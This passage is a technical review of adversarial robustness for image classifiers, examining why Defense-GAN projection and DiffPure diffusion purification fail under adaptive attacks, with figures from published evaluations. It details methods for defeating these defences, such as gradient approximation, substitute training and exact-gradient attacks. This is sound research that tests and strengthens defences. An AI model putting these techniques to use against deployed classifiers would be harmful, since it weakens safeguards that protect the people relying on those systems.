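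These figures are l2 sizes divided by the number of pixels, 784, so 0.0019 corresponds to an l2 size of about 1.45 and 0.0027 to about 2.1. They are much smaller than the typical change per pixel. The root-mean-square change is the l2 size divided by the square root of 784, which is 28. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, it is about 0.05 for the unprotected classifier and 0.08 for images in the generator's range.

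An l2 size of 2.1 is small compared with the perturbations in the original tests of Defense-GAN. The gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3 changes a digit by up to 8.4, and Samangouei and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy against it. Even with perfect projection onto the generator's range, a perturbation a quarter of that length would be enough on average to fool the classifier if the attacker chose one that kept the image within that range.

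Athalye and colleagues report a 1.46-fold increase in distortion. Perfect projection would make the attacker's task somewhat harder, but by much less than one might expect from the noise calculation. If the range were flat and randomly oriented, the factor would be 6.3 with k = 20 and 2.8 with k = 100. A factor of 1.46 would correspond to k of about 370 out of 784 dimensions, far more than a GAN's code usually has. The comparison is rough because neither the range nor the classifier is flat, but it is consistent with the expectation that a classifier is especially sensitive to the directions in which digits vary.

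Even the factor of 1.46 may overstate the benefit. The clean digit usually lies slightly outside the generator's range, so part of the distance of 2.1 is probably representation error. The attacker has to cover that part just to reach the range, before making any change that affects the classifier.

Rejecting images far from the generator's range would not help either, since these digits are in it. Athalye and colleagues conclude that the principle behind Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy. However, Defense-GAN's actual search does not project images perfectly onto the range, and this particular attack fails against it.

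### Whether the digit has really changed

A defender could reply that some of these images are not adversarial. A search through codes can turn a 4 into something that people would also call a 9, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Morlock and Wang (2020) raise this objection to the overpowered attack in *MAD-VAE*. They show a digit that appears to have changed category after a perturbation with an l2 size of 3.8, and argue that l2 distance is a poor measure of how different two digits look.

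Morlock and Wang came to this view after a surprising result. They had modified a defence based on a variational autoencoder, partly by training it to keep the codes of different digits apart. Accuracy against five standard attacks rose from about 97% to between 98% and 99%, but under the overpowered attack it fell by their stricter measure from 33.5% to between 27.3% and 32.9% for the three modified versions. They suspect that the attack pulled codes towards the clusters of other digits, so that the images really did change category. They call this conjecture and did not count how often it happened.

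The objection is reasonable, but it probably applies less to the adversarial digits of Athalye and colleagues. Their perturbations had a mean l2 size of 2.1, little more than half the size of the one in Morlock and Wang's example. Some digits could still have changed much more than the mean. People would have to label the altered images to settle the matter.

### Images between the classes

A generator's range can also contain images that belong to no category. Because a standard generator's range is connected, it can't cover separate groups of images, such as real 4s and real 9s, without containing images in between.

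Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, try to make this precise. They assume that each category has its own manifold, that these manifolds do not touch, and that real images are points on them plus a little random noise. They consider the region where the density of images is at least some threshold λ. They prove that if the manifolds are far enough apart compared with the noise, then for some λ this region contains all the manifolds but keeps different categories in separate pieces.

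Their second theorem is about the generator. Suppose the codes come from a mixture of n_Z bell curves, the data has n_X separate manifolds, and the generator is continuous. If

$$n_Z < n_X$$

then, according to the theorem, the high-density regions of real and generated images have different numbers of pieces. It would follow that the generator produces some images with density at least λ that are improbable as real images. A standard GAN has n_Z = 1, so any data with two or more separate categories would cause the problem.

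The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the data are numbers in two categories, each a single point with a little noise around it, so the density has two narrow humps. A continuous, increasing function can turn one bell curve into this density by stretching out the middle until the density there is very low. The real and generated densities are then identical, although n_Z is 1 and n_X is 2. The proof assumes that high-density codes always produce high-density images, but stretching lowers the density.

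In the example, the generator can still produce every number between the two humps, though it rarely does. This is enough to cause trouble for plain projection, which looks for the nearest image in the generator's range and ignores how rarely the generator would produce it. The search can therefore return an in-between image, however low its density.

They also guarantee that the classifier changes its answer somewhere within the range. As you move gradually from a code for a 4 to a code for a 9, the generated image changes continuously, but the classifier's answer has to switch at some point. Two almost identical generated images on either side of that point get different answers. Pairs like those that Ilyas and colleagues found must therefore exist for any classifier that distinguishes at least two kinds of generated image.

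Topology alone does not show that such pairs lie close to ordinary clean images. If the 4s and 9s are far apart, the switch could happen halfway between them, too far from any clean image for a small perturbation to reach. The measurements by Athalye and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they start from real digits.

### Experiments on separate classes

Jang and colleagues tested their argument on three patterns of points in a plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and one circle inside another. Each category was one curve, with 1,000 training points and a little Gaussian noise. Their generators were Real NVP models, which, like Glow, are invertible.

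The experiments compared ordinary generators with "class-aware" ones. An ordinary generator drew its codes from several bell curves, one fewer than the number of categories. A class-aware generator had one curve for each category and learned to produce that category from it. Plots of the high-density regions showed false connections between categories for the ordinary generators, while the class-aware ones generally kept the categories separate.

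They then moved points 0.2 away from their curves, at right angles, and measured how far each projected point was from the original point. The table gives the average errors.

| Pattern | Ordinary generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Class-aware training reduced the error by 70% or more in every case. But if the errors are in the same units as the perturbation, leaving the points alone would have given an error of 0.2. By that measure, the ordinary generators were much worse than doing nothing, while the class-aware ones were only slightly better on two patterns and worse on the third.

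Perfect projection onto a range that contains the original point can't produce an error above twice the perturbation, or 0.4. All three ordinary generators exceeded this bound on average, so much of their error must come from failed searches or inaccurate generators, and not from bridges alone. Jang and colleagues show an example in which the search started on the wrong half-moon and stayed there. The class-aware method avoids this problem by starting a separate search for each category, so the table does not isolate the effect of topology. When Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starting points, the class-aware method still produced decision boundaries closer to the ideal ones, but they show this only in pictures.

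Separate bell curves also don't remove the bridges completely, because the curves overlap in their far tails and the set of all codes is still connected. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by penalising improbable codes during the search, which is necessary anyway with an invertible generator. Even then, the result depended on how they arranged the curves. When they placed the two curves side by side instead of one above the other, the class-aware generator again connected the half-moons.

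The experiments illustrate the mechanism well, but they involve neither images nor GANs. They use two-dimensional data and a two-number code, so there is no thin range that could remove noise. Real categories may also touch. If some handwritten shapes are halfway between a 4 and a 9, the true data also has a bridge there, and the generator should include it.

### On or off the data manifold

The adversarial digits in a GAN's range may be unrealistic images that the classifier never learned to handle, or realistic digits outside its training set that it misclassifies. A better generator could eliminate the unrealistic images but not the mistakes on realistic digits, because even a generator whose range matched the data manifold exactly would return a realistic digit unchanged. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial images exist on the data manifold itself.

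Nobody knows the data manifold of real images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, therefore used artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to decide which sphere a point was on.

A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack then moved points along their own sphere to increase the classifier's loss, returning them to the sphere after every step. It found errors on average only 0.18 away from a point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Perfect projection onto the data manifold would not remove these errors, because the misclassified points are already on it.

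Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem. For any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error on that sphere is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million still gives only about 0.23. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one calls the pole. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, the cap has to extend almost to the equator to contain 1% of the sphere, so most points are close to it.

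The theorem allows for a perfect classifier, and some classifiers did much better on this data. Gilmer and colleagues built a network from squared units that reached a perfect solution with unlimited training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that an idealised Bayesian network can't have adversarial examples on the spheres if it is built so that rotating a point around the centre doesn't change its answer. These results show that errors on the manifold come from imperfect learning and are not inevitable, but image classifiers also learn imperfectly.

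A bigger question is whether the spheres resemble the manifolds that images lie on. The surface of a sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions, while Pope and colleagues' estimates for MNIST and ImageNet were all below 50. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. It may have missed some, but the result suggests that the effect is weaker on manifolds with as few dimensions as images appear to have.

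Their own test on MNIST also points to a difference. They constructed a set that contained about 1% of digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from a random digit. A typical trained network got 0.7% of digits wrong, but its nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. Errors therefore don't have to be this close at that error rate, and a network with the same accuracy could in principle be much more robust.

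### Limits for smooth generators

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the data come from a smooth generative model, in which a small change to the code makes only a small change to the image, and derives limits on how robust any classifier can be. Defense-GAN's projection step and the classifier that follows it together form a classifier, so these limits would apply to Defense-GAN too.

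A known property of normal distributions shows how limits like these can arise. Suppose the codes come from a k-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, and the classifier gives one answer for half of the codes and a second answer for the rest. However the codes are divided, at least 95% of them lie within a distance of 2 of a code that gets the other answer. This distance is short when k = 100, since two random codes are then typically about 14 apart. If moving a code by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L, then at least 95% of generated images are within 2L of one that gets the other answer.

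This argument covers every change in the classifier's answer, including correct ones. Even a perfect classifier has to switch between a 4 and a 9 somewhere, and the switch is not an error if the image has become a 9. The argument also assumes that the generator's range is the data manifold. Real photographs lie near that range at best, so for them the argument depends on how well the generator approximates them. Still, it suggests that a smoother generator is not necessarily safer for projection, since a small L puts images with different answers closer together.

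### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found evidence for both sides. They built the FONTS dataset by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they knew the data manifold because they knew how each image was made, but the FONTS images looked more like real images than Gilmer's data did.

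They first attacked a classifier in the usual way, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and then looked for the nearest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original letter, so the perturbation had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. They got a similar result on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. These results support the idea behind Defense-GAN, because a perfect projection onto the manifold would undo these attacks.

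However, the test was easier than a defender's task. When Stutz and colleagues projected an attacked letter, they fixed its font and category at the correct values and searched only over its position, shape and size, so the search could not have returned a different letter. A real defender doesn't know the category, which the classifier has to predict.

They then searched for adversarial images on the manifold by changing the code instead of the pixels. To count, an image had to fool the classifier while its original category y remained the most probable one:

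$$p(y\,|\,\tilde{x}) > p(y'\,|\,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other category } y'$$

This rules out the problem that Morlock and Wang describe. In practice, Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each category, so changing the code of an 8 should produce only other 8s. They found adversarial images of this kind on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA faces. The changes were meaningful ones, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, rather than the noise-like patterns of ordinary attacks.

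Stutz and colleagues found these images much harder to produce than ordinary adversarial ones, and they usually required larger changes to the pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports the opposite. The results may differ partly because the two groups approximated the manifold and limited the attack differently, so neither result shows how common such images are.

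The amount of training data also affected the two kinds of attack differently. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, and the ordinary error rate fell similarly. Attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before, unless the training included adversarial examples. The researchers conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes on new images, which an attacker finds by searching.

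This gives defenders their best reply to the objection. Projection could remove perturbations that move an image off the manifold, and more training data could gradually reduce the classifier's remaining mistakes on it. But this reply works only if the generator's range is very close to the data manifold. Otherwise the range will contain unrealistic images, and training on realistic images doesn't ensure that the classifier will label those correctly.

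The generators that Stutz and colleagues trained did not meet this condition. Except on FONTS, where they also had the true manifold, the "manifold" they searched was a generator's learned range. They acknowledge that the resulting images were not always on the true manifold, such as a misshapen A from a generator trained on FONTS. The CelebA generators were worse, and most of their adversarial faces were not very realistic. Even so, perfectly projecting an adversarial image from any of these generators onto that generator's range would return the image unchanged, whether or not it looked like a real letter or face.

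## Whether an imperfect search gives protection of its own

Defense-GAN's search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it does not return exactly the nearest image in the generator's range. Even an image that the generator can produce comes back slightly changed. This is why the adversarial digits of Athalye and colleagues, which would still be misclassified after a perfect projection, failed against the real Defense-GAN. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the point where the classifier's answer switches, and a small error in the search can switch it back.

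A defender can therefore reply that the objection applies only to a perfect projector, which nobody has built. To account for the search's errors, an attacker would need to know how the search responds to small changes in the image, and that is hard to compute.

### Gradients through the search

From a starting code z₀, with step size α, the search repeats

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_z\|G(z_t)-x\|_2^2$$

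for L steps. An attacker who wants the gradient has to apply the chain rule through all of them, which Samangouei and colleagues argue becomes prohibitive when L is large. As evidence, they report that classifier A's accuracy on MNIST under the white-box gradient-sign attack was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But a short search also reproduces clean digits badly. With no attack at all, classifier F's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.6% between the same two settings, so the improvement may have had little to do with the attack.

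An attacker could also get the gradient without applying the chain rule to the search. If the range were flat and the search ran to the end, its output would be Px, where P is the projection onto the range. The gradient would then be P, which the attacker could work out from the generator alone.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. A defence might include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It might make random choices, so that the gradient from one run is misleading for the next. Or it might repeat a computation so many times that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. Defense-GAN makes random choices and repeats a computation many times.

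The original tests of Defense-GAN gave warning signs that the attacker's gradients might be useless. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually fool any classifier, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no such limit, fooled Defense-GAN on only 30% of images for the weakest classifier and under 5% for the strongest. Black-box attacks also did better than white-box ones. Giving the attacker the random starting codes made little difference, as one would expect if the gradients were useless with or without them.

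Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented without proof as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven of them, including Defense-GAN, relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's attacks broke Defense-GAN partly and the other six completely.

### Approximating the gradient

They attacked Defense-GAN by running the search normally but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Write g(x) for the image that the search returns and f for the classifier's loss. The attack uses

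$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \;\text{ evaluated at }\; g(x)$$

which would be exact if g left every image unchanged. The approximation is reasonable because the defence is supposed to return an image close to the one it received. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so it needs more steps than usual.

The flat case shows why this can work and what it costs. If the classifier's score is w·x, the protected score is w·Px and its true gradient is Pw, but the approximation gives w. Moving the image a distance ρ along w changes the protected score by

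$$\rho\,\frac{w\cdot Pw}{\|w\|_2} = \rho\,\frac{\|Pw\|_2^2}{\|w\|_2}$$

This is never negative, so the attack moves the score in the intended direction unless projection removes w completely. But moving along Pw would have changed the score by ρ‖Pw‖, so the approximate attack needs a perturbation ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ times as large as the best attack does. In the flat case, perfect projection weakens the best attack by the same factor. With the factor of 1.46 that Athalye and colleagues measured, the approximate attack would need a perturbation with an l2 size of about 3.1, compared with 2.1 for the best attack.

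The approximate attack reduced the real Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The largest successful perturbation had a normalised size of 0.0051, or an l2 size of about 4.0. This partial break doesn't show whether the remaining 55% of digits were safe or the attack was too weak to find perturbations that would have worked. The flat calculation gives some reason to think the attack was too weak.

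The approximation also helps explain why Ilyas and colleagues' 2017 attack mostly failed. They built the attack against an imitation of their projection step, which replaced the search entirely, and then tried it on the real system. Athalye and colleagues replaced the search only when computing the gradient. They broke PixelDefend with this kind of partial replacement, but a full replacement was completely ineffective against it. The 2017 failure was therefore weak evidence that the projection step was secure.

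### Attacks that bypass the search

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked Defense-GAN at its original settings without using even an approximate gradient through the search. Projection lowered their classifier's accuracy on clean digits from 99.3% to 97.1%. The table compares two standard attacks with two of their own.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean l2 size |
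|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign attack on a substitute classifier, ε = 0.3 | 7% | 6.25 |
| Attack on four other classifiers at once, best setting | 18% | 6.33 |
| Attack on substitutes trained on Defense-GAN's outputs | 80% | 4.00 |
| Attack on a substitute trained on noisy digits | 100% | 3.23 |

For the third attack, they added random noise to digits, recorded the protected classifier's scores, and trained substitutes to reproduce them. This took 156 seconds per image, so they tried only 15 images. They suspect the attack did not work better because projection removed so much of the random noise that the scores hardly varied, which left the substitutes little to learn from.

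The most successful attack was simpler. They trained an ordinary classifier on digits with heavy random noise, without using Defense-GAN, and made perturbations that fooled it. They then tested these on the classifier defended by Defense-GAN until one fooled it three times in a row, since the defense's random starting codes can change the result. After each failure, they looked for a perturbation that made the ordinary classifier wrong by a wider margin. This worked on all 100 digits they tried. A classifier that can recognize very noisy digits probably relies on whole strokes, so fooling it means changing the strokes, and a generator of digits can reproduce such changes.

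All 100 altered digits also passed Defense-GAN's detector, which rejects images that the generator can't reproduce well. Hashemi and colleagues had set a lenient threshold of 0.0536, the largest reconstruction error for any clean digit that the protected classifier got right. The largest error among the altered digits was 0.0431. A threshold strict enough to catch some of them would also have rejected some clean digits.

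The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so its 100% success rate matters less than the mean perturbation size of 3.23. That is larger than the 2.1 needed with perfect projection, but about half the size of the perturbations from the standard attacks, which mostly failed. Someone who had tried only the standard attacks would have concluded that Defense-GAN was fairly secure.

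### Pairs of codes

Ilyas and colleagues' search for pairs of codes, the overpowered attack, deals with the imperfect search in a more general way. Its limit of 2η + ε on the distance between the two generated images comes from the triangle inequality, applied to a clean image x and a perturbed copy x′ that the defence accepts:

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le \|G(z)-x\|_2 + \|x-x'\|_2 + \|x'-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

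Here η is the largest reconstruction error that the defence accepts and ε is the largest perturbation. Nothing in this argument requires z or z′ to be the best code. The search can start badly, stop early or make random choices, and the limit still holds. The attack therefore looks for the worst pair that a search could return:

$$\max_{z,z'}\|C(G(z))-C(G(z'))\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

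where C is the classifier's list of probabilities for the categories. The maximum is an upper limit on the change in the protected classifier's output, including any change caused by the search's mistakes. As in the attack on a perfect projector, the gradient never passes through the search.

The limit can be far too pessimistic. If Hashemi and colleagues' threshold of 0.0536 is an average over pixels, as its size suggests, it corresponds to an η of about 6.5. The two images could then be at least 13 apart, more than three times the distance at which Morlock and Wang found that one digit seemed to turn into another. Every classifier that can tell digits apart would fail this test. The limit is useful only if the generator reproduces clean images closely enough to allow a small η.

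Gradient search also can't prove that a classifier is safe. It may miss the worst pair, so finding none doesn't mean that none exists.

Ilyas and colleagues first tried the method in 2017 on their gender classifier for CelebA faces. They allowed the two faces in each pair to be an l2 distance of about 1.6 apart, typically 0.014 per colour value on a scale from −1 to 1. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were acceptably close, and the classifier labelled the two faces differently in 57% of those. Many of the faces were ambiguous even to people.

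None of these pairs fooled the complete defence. The researchers attributed this to errors in the search. At the time they still presented projection as an effective defence, but wrote that they "would not hope to base its security on the noise" from the search.

By 2019 the same group had adapted the search for pairs into an attack on Defense-GAN. Morlock and Wang write that the group ran the attack at several values of a parameter that makes the result more robust to the defence's noise. A digit counted as correct only if the classifier got it right at every value. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 3%, or to 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings.

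Morlock and Wang's objection applies to this result too. Some of the digits may have changed category, so the true accuracy could be somewhat higher than 3%. But Hashemi and colleagues' attack, which changed pixels instead of codes, also fooled Defense-GAN on every digit. Large changes to pixels can also change a digit's category, but it would be surprising if such category changes explained nearly all of the failures in both tests.

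### Training on the pairs

The pairs can also be used to improve a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues added them to its training by minimising

$$\mu\,\max_{z,z'}\|C(G(z))-C(G(z'))\|_2^2 + (1-\mu)\,J$$

over the classifier's parameters, where the maximum covers only pairs of similar images, J is the ordinary classification loss and μ sets the balance between the two. The classifier learns to give similar outputs for similar images while still labelling the training images correctly. The first term needs no labels, which is an advantage when an image is ambiguous.

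On CelebA in 2017, this training left accuracy on clean images at 97%. When the attack was repeated, the classifier gave different answers for 22% of the pairs, down from 57%. The average KL divergence between its probabilities for the two images, a measure of how much they differ, fell much further, from 2.47 to 0.08. Some pairs will always get different labels, but after training the classifier was usually unsure about both images in such a pair, instead of being confident of opposite answers.

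In 2019, adversarial training with the pairs raised robust accuracy on MNIST from 91.88% to 96.26% for perturbations of l2 size up to 1.5, which more than halved the errors. This is a more promising use of a generator than projection, because it improves the classifier itself and does not depend on a search being hard to attack. However, the result covers only fairly small perturbations. Those that Hashemi and colleagues used against Defense-GAN were about twice as large on average.

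### Cost to the attacker

The reply is right that an imperfect search makes an attack harder. An attacker cannot count on every adversarial image in the generator's range working, and several competent groups failed to break the whole system at first. Fooling the real Defense-GAN also took larger perturbations than fooling a perfect projection should. But the figures come from different classifiers, and nobody has shown that any of the attacks found the smallest perturbation that works, so the real difference may be smaller.

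Difficulty in finding adversarial images is not evidence that few exist, because gradient masking may only be hiding them. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. Even the slow attack on Defense-GAN took less than three minutes per image, and the defender has to run the search on every image, whether or not it has been attacked.

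Relying on the search's errors also conflicts with the purpose of projection. More steps and restarts let the search copy a clean image more accurately, but they bring it closer to a perfect projector, which the adversarial digits in the generator's range would fool. Running fewer steps preserves the errors but lowers accuracy on clean images.

### What a sound test includes

A test that uses an adaptive attack can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

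An attack on a projection defence should target the complete system, with the real search running on every candidate image. The attacker should look for both pixel perturbations and adversarial images in the generator's range, because each approach can miss what the other finds. If the search starts from random codes, the attacker should average the gradient over many starts, and the tester should check that the attack works when the starts are fixed.

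Some of the tests should use no gradients, to check for gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacks that only query the system and attacks transferred from a similar classifier. If either succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack is probably faulty. Failure of these attacks is less informative for Defense-GAN, because randomness in a defence can also defeat the usual query-based attacks.

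Several simple checks can reveal a broken attack. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack much more successful, it had not finished. The attack should also do better than random noise of the same size, and allowing larger changes should eventually reduce the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. The Carlini–Wagner result in the original Defense-GAN tests fails this last check.

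An image should count as safe only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, because an attacker needs only one to work. In Morlock and Wang's results, Defense-VAE, which replaces the search with an encoder trained on attacked images, had an accuracy of 44.4% when they pooled the images from several versions of the overpowered attack, but 33.5% when a digit had to be classified correctly under every version. If the defence can reject images, the attack must get past the detector as well as fool the classifier, and the tester should report how many clean images the detector rejects at each threshold.

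Researchers disagree about how much of the design of adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues say it can't be, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from components of earlier ones. On 24 defences, it roughly matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of attacks, and for ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. A program like this can show that a standard test was too weak, but it may miss an attack that needs a new idea.

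## The view that a better generative model rescues the idea

Supporters of purification can attribute Defense-GAN's failure to its GAN. A GAN can leave out whole kinds of image, and the search for a code is slow and can stop at a poor match. Samangouei and colleagues also tested their defence only on digits, clothing and faces. A model that covered the full range of natural images and needed no search might remove adversarial perturbations, as originally argued.

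Diffusion models seem to meet both conditions. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise ε to a clean image and adjusts a network ε̂ to predict that noise from the noisy image x_t, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t, t)\|_2^2$$

where t indicates how much noise there is. Every training image counts towards this average, so a network that handled bearded faces badly would have a higher loss on every bearded face. A GAN's generator has no such direct penalty for a kind of image that it never produces. Diffusion models also did much better than StyleGAN2 in Xia and colleagues' restoration tests.

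### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model trained in the ordinary way and works as follows:

1. Shrink the image x slightly and add Gaussian noise ε, which gives x_t = √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε. The closer ᾱ is to 1, the less noise there is.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise in the current image, and subtract a small part of it.
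3. Add a smaller amount of fresh noise. (Some later versions skip this.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise should be left, then classify the result.

Defense-GAN relies on its generator being unable to reproduce the perturbation. DiffPure adds noise intended to mask the perturbation, then produces a plausible image from the noisy input. It cannot rely on the same limitation as Defense-GAN, because a diffusion model starts from as many random numbers as the image has values and can therefore generate almost any image, though most are extremely unlikely. In this respect DiffPure is closer to PixelDefend than to Defense-GAN.

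Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as more noise is added to both. With enough noise they are almost identical, but little of the original picture remains, so the theorem is useful only if moderate noise is enough.

At practical noise levels, the noise is much larger than the perturbation overall but smaller along the perturbation's own direction. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255 per colour value and measured an average perturbation length of about 1.08, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. With ᾱ = 0.9, which is close to their main setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per value on the same scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a total length of about 9. Because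 this noise is spread over 3,072 directions, it typically amounts to only 0.17 along the perturbation's direction, about a sixth of the perturbation's length. The attacker chose that direction because the classifier responds to it, so noise alone would not hide the perturbation, and the denoising network has to remove it.

### How much noise to use

A simple case shows what the network can remove. Suppose that images vary along some direction with variance σ², following a bell curve, and that the added noise has variance s². The best estimate of the clean value keeps only a fraction of the noisy image's distance from the average, namely

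$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}$$

At noise level s = 0.3, a perturbation shrinks to about 0.1% of its length in a direction where images hardly vary (σ = 0.01), but keeps about 92% in a direction where they vary a lot (σ = 1). Projection onto a flat range is the extreme case, in which the two fractions are 0 and 1. More noise shrinks the perturbation further in the high-variance direction, but it removes the image's own content there at the same rate. The diffusion model then replaces the lost content with random plausible content, which may belong to a different category.

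*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off for DiffPure on ImageNet, under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with a limit of 4/255. The diffusion time runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise).

| Diffusion time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
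| 0.4 | 61.7% | 41.7% |

Raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy by almost eight points and reduced clean accuracy by one. At 0.4 both fell, because the classifier could no longer recognise many of the purified images even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, *ADBM* (2024) found that robust accuracy kept rising and clean accuracy kept falling as the noise increased, so the best setting depends on the images.

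### Re-evaluating DiffPure

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also reported beating adversarial training by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. These would be impressive results for a defence that never trains on attacked images.

The attack needed a gradient through the whole reverse process. The usual way to compute one is to store the network's intermediate results at every step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards. They described the results as full gradients, but the numerical solution is only approximate, and stronger attacks sharply reduced the defense's accuracy.

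Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), used PGD with 200 steps and averaged the gradients over repeated random runs. To save memory, they computed the gradients through a shortened reverse process with fewer, longer steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a second loss that makes the denoising steps deviate from their normal path. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through every step. Their method saves only the image at each step and recalculates the rest when needed, which roughly doubles the time but keeps memory use constant. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in each evaluation.

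| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened reverse process | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Additional loss on the denoising steps | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with adaptive step sizes, exact gradients | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with fixed step size, exact gradients | 41.76% |

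*ADBM* reported a similar figure, 45.83%. These tests used only about 500 images each, so chance could account for most of the differences between 42% and 47%, but not for the fall from 70.64%.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. If an attacker tries many images and counts the first failure, some failures will be due to unlucky noise in a single run. Du and colleagues repeated the *DiffAttack* procedure but purified each attacked image 50 times with fresh noise and averaged the classifier's outputs. Accuracy rose from the published 46.88% to 61.57%. Their own figures in the table also average over 50 runs, so a few unlucky runs do not explain them.

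On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Du and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%, and to 34% with another, where they had reported 44.39%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so the margin of error is roughly eight or nine points either way. The first drop is clearly real, but the second is close to the margin.

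The approximation that partly broke Defense-GAN, which ignores the purification step when computing the gradient, hardly works on DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that it left accuracy at 86%, because it assumes that purification returns an image close to the input, and DiffPure's output is not close enough. A tester who relied on this attack would have concluded that DiffPure was almost unbreakable. The same kind of attack had also made an older purifier look more robust than it was. That purifier uses an energy-based model to move an image towards more probable ones over 1,500 small random steps. Its published accuracy under the approximate attack was 54.9%, but a closely related version fell to 6.1% under exact gradients.

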